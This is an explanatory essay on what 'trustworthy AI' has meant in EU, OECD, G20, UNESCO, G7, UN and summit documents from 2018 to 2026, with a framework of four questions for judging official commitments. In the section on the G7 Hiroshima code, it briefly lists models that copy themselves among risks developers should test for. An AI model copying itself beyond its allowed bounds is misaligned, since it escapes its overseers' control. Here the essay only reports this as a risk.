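# What governments and international bodies have meant by "trustworthy AI"

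## Trust, trustworthiness and the documents that use the words

"Trustworthy AI" is the name many governments and international organisations give to the artificial intelligence they want companies to build and people to use. The phrase entered European policy in December 2018, when an expert group advising the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, published draft ethics guidelines with the phrase in their title. By the end of June 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20 were both using it. It has since appeared in summit declarations, national strategies, a United Nations resolution and a European statute.

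*Artificial intelligence by any other name* (Stix, 2022) reviews "ethical AI", "AI for good", "beneficial AI" and "responsible AI", which officials have used for much the same purpose as "trustworthy AI". "Responsible AI" usually refers to the conduct of the people who develop and deploy a system, and the other three phrases refer to the system itself. "Trustworthy" can describe either. Stix thinks the European experts defined their term clearly, but she counts at least five meanings that it combines, including that the technology works safely and that its users experience it as trustworthy. Advertising could lead users to see a system as trustworthy even if it isn't safe.

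### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* recounts. Failed reliance ends in disappointment, while failed trust ends in something closer to betrayal. For example, a traveller who has to catch a train at five in the morning might set an alarm clock and also ask a neighbour to knock on her door. If the clock's battery dies, she will be annoyed. If the neighbour wakes up but can't be bothered to knock, she will feel let down and can fairly reproach him.

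*Reliance* is depending on something because it works predictably, without assuming it has goodwill or duties. *Trust* is the attitude of someone willing to depend on a person, body or thing that could let them down. *Trustworthiness* is the quality of deserving that trust, whether or not anyone gives it.

People can trust someone who is untrustworthy and distrust someone who is trustworthy. A traveller may miss her train because she relied on a charming neighbour who is hopeless at getting up. She may never ask the punctual, kind woman upstairs because she has taken a dislike to her for no good reason. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of savers who trusted too much and gave their money to Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose fund was a fraud. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she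 told her audience. She argued that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and not the rest.

Misplaced trust is the more familiar error, but mistrust can also be misplaced, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They add that people whose group has historically suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that everyone else accepts, so a body that deserves trust today may fail to get it even though no one has made a mistake.

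Usually, one party trusts another to do a particular thing. The traveller trusts her neighbour to knock, but would not necessarily trust him with her savings. The phrase "trustworthy AI" specifies only the party being trusted, not who trusts it or to do what. Philosophers dispute whether people can trust machines or only rely on them, but officials have mostly written as though machines can be trusted.

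### Four readings

Officials who call AI trustworthy may mean that the system deserves trust, that the people behind it do, or that the public trusts it. Recently, some officials have used the related word "trusted" with other countries in mind.

On the *system reading*, "trustworthy" means that the AI system has a set of properties that somebody can test. Engineers who write technical standards favour this reading. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published an overview of trustworthiness in AI in 2020. Luxembourg's official standards portal, the Portail Qualité, reproduces its list of characteristics, which includes reliability, resilience, security, privacy and safety. The list also includes accountability, which is awkward to test for in a machine, since only a person or an organisation can be called to account.

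The *institutional reading* applies "trustworthy" to the people and organisations that build, use and oversee AI, rather than to the machine, and the word amounts to duties that others can hold them to. Stix gives the example of an aeroplane. Passengers do not usually call a plane trustworthy. They rely on its having passed its tests, and if they trust anyone, it is the engineers and institutions that are responsible for those tests.

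Under the *attitude reading*, a government aims for public trust itself and measures progress by surveys and by how many people use AI. The European Commission wrote in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an "ecosystem of trust" should "give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications".

A single document can contain all three of the usual readings of trust in AI. The European High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) that trust in AI includes trust in the technology, in the rules that govern it and in the way businesses and public bodies run it. The group expected user trust to follow.

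In the *partner reading*, which appears in more recent documents, "trusted" is a status that states give to allied states and suppliers. On 12 December 2025 the United States, Korea, Japan and four other countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. The Korea Times (2025) reported that it committed them to a "trusted" supply chain for AI and critical minerals, at a time when the US government wanted to counter China's influence in both. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. The European Commission joined on the EU's behalf in June 2026, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) praises the initiative for improving coordination among "trusted allies and partners".

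G7 leaders used the word in a similar way that month. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at their summit in France. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that the status would give countries outside the United States access to the most advanced American models. Days before the summit, the American company Anthropic had shut off its two most powerful models, saying that the US government would not let foreigners use them.

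Calling something "trusted" means that somebody trusts it, while calling it "trustworthy" means that the trust is also justified. An allied supplier can have trusted status and still sell poor software, and a supplier from a country without that status may sell very good software.

Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, suggests that AI developers and users already misunderstand each other because they use "trust" in different senses. Developers may mean a justified dependence on the knowledge built into a system, and they may be judging the whole process behind it. Users may hear a moral assurance about the answer on the screen, like one an honest friend could give, and stop checking.

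### Four questions for any text

A reader can find out which sense an official text contains, and how much it commits anyone to, by putting four questions to it:

1. Which noun does the word describe?
2. Who would do the trusting?
3. What fact would show the claim to be false?
4. Who could act if it were false?

A government that says only "we will promote trustworthy AI" applies "trustworthy" to the AI, so it claims no quality for itself and demands none of the companies it regulates. It does not say whose trust it wants, and a hospital, its patients and the investors in its software may want different things from the same system. It gives no test for telling trustworthy AI from other AI, and "promote" covers both a speech and a billion-euro programme, so no fact would show the promise to be false. If someone concluded that the government had broken its word, no court or regulator would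 have anything to enforce, and only voters and the press could hold it to account.

More specific wording changes the answers. For example, a health ministry that wants hospitals to use software to sort emergency patients by urgency might make four promises.

- "The software will miss no more than one heart attack in a hundred." This is the system reading. A test can refute the claim, and a regulator with the right powers can take the product off the market.
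- "Hospitals will explain any decision the software makes to the patient within a month." This is the institutional reading. A patient who hears nothing knows that the hospital has failed, and can complain to whatever body the law provides.
- "By 2030 two thirds of patients will be happy for software to assess them." This is the attitude reading. A survey can refute it, but a disappointing survey breaks nobody's duty, and the ministry could hit the target while the software got worse.
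- "Our hospitals will buy only from trusted countries." This is the partner reading. Purchase records would settle it and the ministry could cancel the contract, though a patient would learn nothing about whether the software works.

### The adoption argument

Officials often give an economic reason for wanting AI to be trustworthy, the *adoption argument*. They argue that people will trust AI if it is trustworthy, that they will use it if they trust it, and that the economy and society will benefit if they use it.

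The European experts said in their 2018 draft that ethical and robust AI would "generate user trust" and so speed its uptake, and that without it Europe might forgo "vast economic and social benefits". In the preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the member governments called the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". They also hoped that firms would compete on trustworthiness in the world market. Laux and colleagues describe this emphasis as strategic, because policymakers cannot create trust on command and so signal trustworthiness in the hope that trust and use will follow.

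The argument starts with a fact about systems or institutions and ends with facts about attitudes and sales. Each step is a claim about how people behave, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

### What each kind of document can oblige

The answer to the fourth question, who could act, depends largely on the kind of document. Courts and regulators can enforce binding law, but they cannot directly enforce commitments such as recommendations, declarations and codes of conduct, which lawyers call *soft law*.

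A *recommendation* is advice that governments adopt through an international organisation. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that are not legally binding, but that adhering states are expected to do their best to fulfil. The OECD can also issue binding Decisions, but it chose a recommendation for AI. An OECD committee must report to the Council, the organisation's governing body, on how governments are carrying out the recommendation.

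A *declaration* is a statement that governments issue together, usually at the end of a meeting, and it tends to set out principles or long-term goals. Signing one creates no duty that another party could enforce in court. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have complained that Pax Silica creates no enforceable duties. By mid-2026, the initiative had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

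A *code of conduct* lists practices that companies or other bodies volunteer to follow. It can acquire some force indirectly, because in many countries a consumer regulator can pursue a company for false advertising if it claims to comply and does not.

A *strategy* is a government's plan for itself. Ministers can attach money and instructions to it, and their successors can drop it.

A *statute* is a law that a legislature has passed. Courts and regulators can enforce it with fines, orders or bans. The regulation, the EU's main form of statute, applies directly in every member state. Treaties are also binding, but only on the states that join them, and a citizen may not be able to rely on one in court until national law gives it effect.

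A *technical standard* is a specification that engineers and other experts agree on in a standards body. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract requires it. European law uses *harmonised standards*, which are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a legal presumption that its product complies with the statute.

Four bodies appear repeatedly as sources of these documents. The OECD is a forum in which 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, compare and coordinate their policies. Its AI recommendation had 47 adherents by May 2024, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024). The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The EU also attends, and the group has no formal powers. The G20 is a wider group of large economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, or AI HLEG,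 consisted of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018 to advise it, and its guidelines were not binding. The group received more than 500 comments on its draft before presenting the final text, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

### The main international and European documents

| Date | Document | Issued by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2018 | Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group on AI | Expert advice, for consultation |
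| 8 April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | AI HLEG, for the European Commission | Expert advice |
| 22 May 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | Recommendation |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | Principles, soft law |
| 19 February 2020 | White Paper on Artificial Intelligence | European Commission | Policy paper |
| April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act | European Commission | Draft statute |
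| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture | Recommendation |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 | Principles and voluntary code |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the first AI safety summit, in the UK | Declaration |
| 8 November 2023 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, first revision | OECD | Recommendation |
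| March 2024 | Resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems | UN General Assembly | Resolution, soft law |
| 3 May 2024 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, second revision | OECD | Recommendation |
| May 2024 | Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence | Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU | Treaty |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Governments at the second AI summit, in Korea | Declaration |
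| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Statute |
| February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Governments at the AI summit in Paris | Declaration |
| 12 December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | United States and six partners | Declaration |
| 17 June 2026 | Joint statement of the Évian summit | G7 | Declaration |
| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | 35 economies, at the second Pax Silica summit | Declaration |

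## The founding texts of 2018 and 2019: the European Union, the OECD and the G20

In its AI strategy of April 2018, the European Commission aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. That June, the Commission appointed the AI HLEG and asked it for two documents, a set of ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI and advice to governments on policy and investment.

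*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the group worked. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knows the process well but also has a reason to defend the result. The group's members came from 28 countries and included academics, company representatives, consumer advocates and trade unionists. They had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it. Several countries, including Denmark, Finland, Canada and Japan, were already working on their own principles. The group did not want to add another list that companies could sign for publicity, so it tried to work out what a developer should do.

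### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI gave trustworthy AI two components in its draft. The first, "ethical purpose", meant respecting fundamental rights, existing law and core ethical principles. The second was technical robustness, which the group included because people with good intentions can still do harm with technology they have not mastered.

To define ethical purpose, the group started from the rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, derived ethical principles from them, and then looked for values that would put the principles into practice. It used human dignity as an example. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which gives a principle of autonomy. They cannot choose freely without enough information, which gives the value of informed consent.

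The group took five principles from a project called AI4People: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. AI4People had condensed 45 existing principles into the four of medical ethics and added "explicability", which requires that people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it. The group derived ten requirements from the five principles, followed by a preliminary list of questions that organisations could ask about their own systems.

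The draft has a glossary with an entry for "Trustworthy AI" but none for "trust". The executive summary requires the AI itself to respect fundamental rights, while the glossary requires "its development, deployment and use" to comply with them. If a police force used an accurate face recognition system to follow a journalist, the system might pass every technical test, but under the glossary's wording its use would not be trustworthy, and the police would be at fault.

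The members were equally vague about whose trust they wanted and why. They wrote that AI should be "demonstrably worthy of trust", which requires evidence, but they also listed "trust optimization towards users" among the good purposes AI could serve. A company could increase its users' trust by giving its chatbot a warm voice, without improving its answers.

### Objections to the draft

The public had six weeks to comment, until 1 February 2019. The Dutch government's *Non paper NL Ministry of Interior and Kingdom relations* (2019) supported the draft and praised its balance between risks and opportunities. The Brussels office of the Protestant Church in Germany, the EKD (2019), thought the experts had given concrete examples of the opportunities but left the risks vague. It called the draft "business-friendly" and singled out a passage in which the experts proposed using ethics to develop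 a "unique brand of AI". Smuha reports that some commenters found the tone too negative and others found it too optimistic.

The most consequential complaint concerned the law. The Conference of European Churches (2019), a fellowship of 114 churches, challenged the experts' confidence that "no legal vacuum currently exists" because European regulation already applied to AI. Ethical guidelines can ask companies to do more than the law requires if existing law covers AI, but if it doesn't, they may end up as a substitute for rules that nobody has passed.

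According to Smuha, many commenters said that the draft confused ethics with law, and the harshest suspected "ethics-washing", or adopting ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2019), an American digital rights organisation, was more favourable and credited the experts with not relying on ethics alone. It worried about companies' own ethics codes, which let one firm, or one team inside it, decide what is best for everyone its system affects. That worry also applies to the experts' checklist, since companies would fill it in themselves.

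Other commenters objected to the title. People trust other people, they argued, so nobody can properly call a machine trustworthy.

### The final guidelines of April 2019

The group asked a small "legal task force" of its members to go through the text and remove any confusion between ethics and law. The task force split "ethical purpose" in two, and trustworthy AI now had three components:

- *lawful*: it complies with all applicable laws and regulations
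- *ethical*: it adheres to ethical principles and values
- *robust*: it is sound both technically and in its social setting

The group stressed that each component is necessary but none is sufficient. By this standard, a company could not substitute an ethics policy for obeying the law, or claim to be trustworthy merely because it had broken no law. The group also repeated that its guidelines were voluntary and did not replace regulation.

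The final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI answered the objection that trust does not apply to machines by widening the term. A new paragraph in the introduction extends trustworthiness to "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context". A new glossary entry for "trust", taken from academic literature, covers both beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability and the willingness to depend on that party when there is a risk. In that entry, the expert group conceded that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and said it wanted trust to cover the people and processes behind AI as well as the systems themselves.

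The group dropped "do good" from its five principles, leaving respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha counts "do good" among the most disputed points and says that on such points members often did not split according to the interests they represented.

The ten requirements became seven. Judging by their names, the group merged the ten into six and added one on society and the environment.

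| Requirement in the final guidelines | What it covers | Requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, people's ability to make their own decisions, human supervision | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Robustness; safety |
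| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, control of access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, telling people that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected | Non-discrimination; design for all |
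| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, effects on democracy | None |
| Accountability | Auditing, reporting and reducing harm, handling trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

Engineers can test for some of these, such as accuracy and resistance to attack. Others are duties that only people can perform. For example, a patient whom a system has misdiagnosed has to seek redress from a hospital or a manufacturer. Nobody has a test for effects on democracy, which are hard to attribute to any single system.

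Summaries of the guidelines tend to lose this mixture. Smuha writes that the three components apply to the "actors and processes" involved in AI. The European Commission's web page about the guidelines presents the seven requirements as ones that "AI systems should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy", which suggests that trustworthiness is a property of the system.

The group also gave firmer advice about conflicts between principles. In the draft it had said there was "no set way" to deal with them. In the final version it asked organisations to look for an ethically acceptable trade-off and, if they could find none, not to go ahead with the system in that form. This is the closest the guidelines come to a prohibition, and the organisation that wants to use the system decides whether it applies.

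The checklist was the least finished part. The members had hoped to test it on real cases before publishing but ran out of time, so they persuaded the Commission to run a pilot, which lasted from June to December 2019. They published the revised checklist in July 2020 as a self-assessment tool.

### What the signatures meant

The group had to adopt its documents by consensus, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. After nine meetings, all 52 members signed without dissent, but they added a note on the first page that not every member agreed with every statement.

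They argued longest over whether to warn about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and about machines that make their own moral judgments. Smuha says they were still debating this in the last hour of their last meeting. The public comments were also divided on the question.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, publicly criticised the guidelines within days. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he describes them as "a compromise of which I am not proud" and as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He complains that the group ignored long-term risks and hard problems such as explaining how systems reach their decisions. He also calls the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense". Even so, he considered the guidelines the best in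 the world on the subject, because the United States and China had nothing comparable.

Metzinger wanted "red lines" around uses of AI that nobody should pursue, and thought that only the next European Commission could draw them. The group had listed covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as "critical concerns" that people should consider carefully, which left developers free to proceed after considering them.

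His article makes the consensus look weaker than the list of signatures does, since members could sign a text they didn't think was right if they thought it was better than nothing.

### Two expert groups at work at once

While the European experts were drafting, the OECD had more than 50 experts of its own working on principles for AI.

| Date | European Union | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Commission calls for experts | |
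| May 2018 | | Digital policy committee agrees to form an expert group |
| June 2018 | AI HLEG first meets | |
| September 2018 | Second meeting | Expert group first meets, in Paris |
| November 2018 | Fourth meeting | Second meeting, in Paris |
| 18 December 2018 | AI HLEG publishes its draft | |
| January 2019 | Sixth meeting | Third meeting, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| February 2019 | Public comments close; seventh and eighth meetings | Fourth and last meeting, in Dubai |
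| March 2019 | Ninth and last meeting before adoption | Committee approves the draft Recommendation (14–15 March) |
| 8 April 2019 | AI HLEG publishes the final guidelines | |
| 22 May 2019 | | Council adopts the Recommendation |

The OECD probably took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from the European group, the AI HLEG. Smuha says that the OECD decided to use the AI HLEG's concept, that several people sat on both groups and that the Commission was a member of the OECD's. The dates fit, since the European draft appeared halfway through the OECD group's four meetings. The OECD seems to have taken the phrase from that draft or from the shared members rather than from the final European text, because its committee approved its own text more than three weeks before the final one was published.

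However, Smuha was on one side of this exchange. In its history of the Recommendation, the OECD credits its own experts and mentions the European Union only among the bodies whose work its committee should take into account.

The OECD wanted trust in AI for economic reasons before either group met. It says its committee agreed in May 2018 to look for principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The OECD was already pursuing this aim when the Europeans gave it a name.

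### The OECD Recommendation of 2019

The OECD's member governments copied the European phrase "trustworthy AI" but not its definition. They used the phrase throughout their Recommendation without defining it, though they defined five other terms: AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI knowledge, AI actors and stakeholders.

The governments that adopted the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence came closest to defining trustworthy AI in the heading of its first section, "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The five principles deal with growth that benefits everyone, respect for human rights and fairness, openness about how systems work, their safety and security, and accountability. Read literally, the heading describes how people should look after AI that is already trustworthy. The governments never said that a system meeting the principles would count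 as trustworthy or that one failing them would not, though many readers have treated the principles as a definition.

In one sentence of the preamble, the OECD governments recognised that "trust is a key enabler of digital transformation" and then called trustworthiness a key factor in adoption. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of machines, so a government could accept one claim and reject the other.

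The governments recommended that states "promote and implement" the principles, and called on "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in building or running AI, to do the same according to their roles. Although the governments wrote in the preamble about the trustworthiness of systems, almost every sentence in the five principles gives a task to people or organisations. AI actors should respect human rights, disclose information, keep records that make decisions traceable and manage risks. Only one sentence in the 2019 text has "AI systems" as its subject, and it says they should be robust, secure and safe.

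The principles are also loosely worded. AI actors should give information "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art", and they should be accountable "based on their roles", but the governments did not specify to whom. Under the first principle, "stakeholders" should engage in responsible stewardship. The definition of "stakeholders" includes anyone affected by AI, so someone refused a loan by a bank's software would share that responsibility.

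Smuha calls the OECD's principles relatively abstract and notes that the Europeans went further, for example by asking for audits of systems above a certain level of risk. As late as 2022, Stix considered the EU the only governmental body to have defined its preferred term through clear and verifiable requirements. This overstates how clear and verifiable the requirement on society and democracy is, but the contrast with the OECD is fair.

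### What the OECD changed in 2024

Governments revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 they updated the definition of an AI system, partly to cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024 they rewrote several of the principles.

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the original preamble's sentences about trust and adoption word for word. It still does not define "trustworthy AI", but it does change the duties.

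| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", which should also address misuse |
| Understanding a decision | AI actors should give information that enables people affected to understand the outcome | "Where feasible and useful", they should give plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind it |
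| Challenging a decision | People harmed should be able to challenge it using plain information on the factors and logic | AI actors should give information that enables people harmed to challenge it |
| Dangerous systems | No provision for stopping them | Mechanisms should exist to override, repair or decommission them safely |
| False information | No provision | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression |
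| Risk management | Covers risks such as privacy, security, safety and bias | Adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and cooperation with suppliers and users |
| Reports on progress | After five years, and "regularly thereafter" | Within five years of the revision, and at least every ten years after that |

The new wording on human control repeats the name of the first European requirement, "human agency and oversight", so some borrowing probably continued after 2019.

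The 2024 changes on transparency strengthened the principle in one way and weakened it in others. In 2019 the governments wanted a man refused a bank loan, for example, to have plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision, so that he could challenge it. In 2024 they described that information more fully, but asked for it only where it was feasible and useful, without saying who would judge. They still wanted him to be able to challenge the refusal, but no longer specified that the information for doing so should be plain. The whole principle was already subject to the state of the art in 2019, so the new condition gave the bank a second excuse for not explaining its decision.

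The governments added the most concrete test in the document to the safety principle, since an inspector could check whether a hospital can switch off a faulty system. They did not say who should ensure that it can. They also moved AI actors' responsibility for traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, which they called the most appropriate place for it. This gave the accountability principle more substance, but the safety principle now consists of statements about systems and mechanisms and makes no person or organisation responsible for them.

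### The G20 principles of June 2019

G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy adopted AI principles in June 2019, and their leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month. The OECD describes these principles as "drawn from" its Recommendation. In an annex to their statement, the ministers reproduced the OECD's principles and policy recommendations almost unchanged and kept the phrase "trustworthy AI" without defining it.

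The G20 gave the OECD's five principles stronger backing than its policy recommendations to governments. It "supported" the principles but only "took note of" the recommendations, which ask governments to consider investing in research, to review their regulations and to help workers whose jobs AI displaces. The OECD had also instructed a committee to monitor what governments did, and the G20 set up no equivalent.

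Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD's Recommendation when it was adopted, including all 36 of the organisation's members at the time. Smuha observes that the G20 added governments that had taken no part in the OECD's work, including China and Russia, and she reads this as support for the principles beyond the West.

That support may have required little of the governments that gave it. The principles ask AI actors to respect human rights and democratic values, and two months earlier Metzinger had described China as far ahead in using AI for mass surveillance of its own population. The Chinese government could sign without changing its policy, because the ministers had not said what would count as a breach. An undefined word also made agreement easier for the other governments, including those that wanted strict regulation and those that wanted none.

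### The four questions

| Text | Which noun does the word describe? | Who would do the trusting? | What fact would show the claim to be false? | Who could act if it were false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG draft, December 2018 | AI, and in places its development and use | Citizens, users and consumers | A breach of existing law, or poor answers on a preliminary checklist | Nobody under the guidelines; courts and regulators if someone broke an existing law |
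| AI HLEG final guidelines, April 2019 | AI systems and the people and processes around them | Mainly the people who use AI or are affected by it | Failure on any of the three components or seven requirements, mostly as the organisation itself judges it | As for the draft |
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | AI and AI systems, with no definition | Nobody in particular | None for "trustworthy"; a failure to disclose information or manage risks would go against the principles | No court or regulator; a committee reports on governments' progress |
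| OECD Recommendation, as revised in 2024 | As in 2019 | As in 2019 | As in 2019, and also the lack of any means of stopping a dangerous system | As in 2019 |
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | AI and AI systems, with no definition | Nobody in particular | As for the OECD in 2019 | Nobody |

Critics' main complaint about the European guidelines was that they were not binding. Smuha replies that the expert group was not to blame, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and the Commission's expert groups have no power to make law.

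In their second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019, the members urged the EU to consider laws requiring traceability, auditing and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The following month Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

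## Declarations by the G7, the United Nations and the AI summits, 2021 to 2026

While the European Commission worked on its promised law, larger groups of governments kept issuing recommendations, codes and declarations. Most of these texts contain the word "trustworthy", but they differ in the adjectives beside it, the noun it describes, and the people whom governments expect to act on it.

### UNESCO's Recommendation, 2021

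UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the agency's member states adopted in November 2021, applies "trustworthiness" mainly to the *life cycle* of AI systems, meaning everything from research and design to dismantling. This is closer to the institutional reading than to the system reading, because a life cycle consists of things that people do. The Recommendation describes trustworthiness as an "outcome" of putting its principles into practice. On that account, an inspector cannot test for trustworthiness separately and can only ask whether developers, owners and regulators did what the principles require.

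The governments also wrote that people "should have good reason to trust" that AI can bring benefits, so popularity alone would not be enough.

UNESCO's members wanted to give societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies", and did not assume that more use is better. In the preamble they respected the wish of some people not to take part in every technological development. In the adoption argument, such people are only customers whom officials have yet to persuade.

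Many of the requests are specific enough to check. States should investigate and redress the harm that AI causes, and should not give AI systems legal personality. Public authorities should consider whether they need AI before considering which kind. People whose rights are affected by a decision should be able to get the reasons for it and make their case to a designated member of staff who can correct it. The governments also wrote that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or *social scoring*, which means rating people on their general behaviour. In 2019, Metzinger had wanted the European experts to propose prohibitions like these.

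A journalist could find out whether a government had done any of these things. A government that had done none of them would risk only embarrassment, because states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis" and monitor themselves.

### The Hiroshima code, 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process. It covered "advanced AI systems", including generative AI and *foundation models*, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. That October the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop such systems, and promised to keep both under review.

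The stated aim of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that the G7 announced the code on the same day that President Biden issued an executive order with the same three adjectives in its title. Officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand, but the overlap does not show who proposed it.

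The G7 did not define "trustworthy", and its drafters used the word in several ways:

- Developers should test their systems to ensure their "trustworthiness, safety and security", which makes trustworthiness something that a test can find.
- They should fund research on the "trustworthiness of advanced AI systems against misuse". Here the word means something like the strength of a lock.
- They should support research on "safety, security, and trust". In the next sentence the same list ends with "trustworthiness", as though the two words meant the same.
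- They should give priority to "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI". This is the heading of the OECD's principles with one adjective added, and it appears in a passage about climate, health and education.

The G7 listed eleven actions for developers, which are clearer than the word "trustworthy". The easiest to check is the third, under which developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should describe the tests for safety and security risks, the system's important limitations, its effects on society, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone can look for the report on a company's website, but it takes an expert to judge its quality.

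Other actions call for developers to use independent external testers as well as their own, and to mark AI-generated content with an identifier where technically feasible. The G7 named the risks developers should look for, including help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that copy themselves.

The code is voluntary, and the G7 allowed each country to implement it in its own way. The drafters sometimes called on organisations to act and sometimes wrote that organisations "commit" to act, although a company that had not endorsed the code had made no such commitment. The governments promised to develop monitoring tools, which later became reports that companies send to the OECD.

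### Bletchley, New York and Seoul

Two days after the G7 announced the code, representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they agreed that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI "in a manner that is safe", so that it is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They also repeated the adoption argument, saying they wanted to "foster public trust and confidence in AI systems" so that AI could fulfil its potential.

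The participants paid particular attention to *frontier AI*, by which they mainly meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the developers of these models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They asked developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, but only in a "context-appropriate" way. The only task they set whose completion an outsider could check was to meet again in 2024.

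In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had introduced. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), uses the same three adjectives as the G7's Hiroshima texts and, unlike the G7, defines them. It says such systems are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and "responsible", protect privacy, respect human rights and international law, and serve sustainable development. The definition covers only civilian AI.

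The states' definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" is strange because it leaves out preventing accidents and resisting attack. "Reliable" is the only item that comes close to either. Someone who read only the definition would probably think it described "ethical AI".

The Assembly was mainly concerned with development. It wanted poorer countries to have access to AI, and it wanted the "safe, secure and trustworthy" standard to promote their digital transformation rather than hinder it. Its firmest request was that states stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law. No court can enforce this request, and each government decides which of its systems the request covers.

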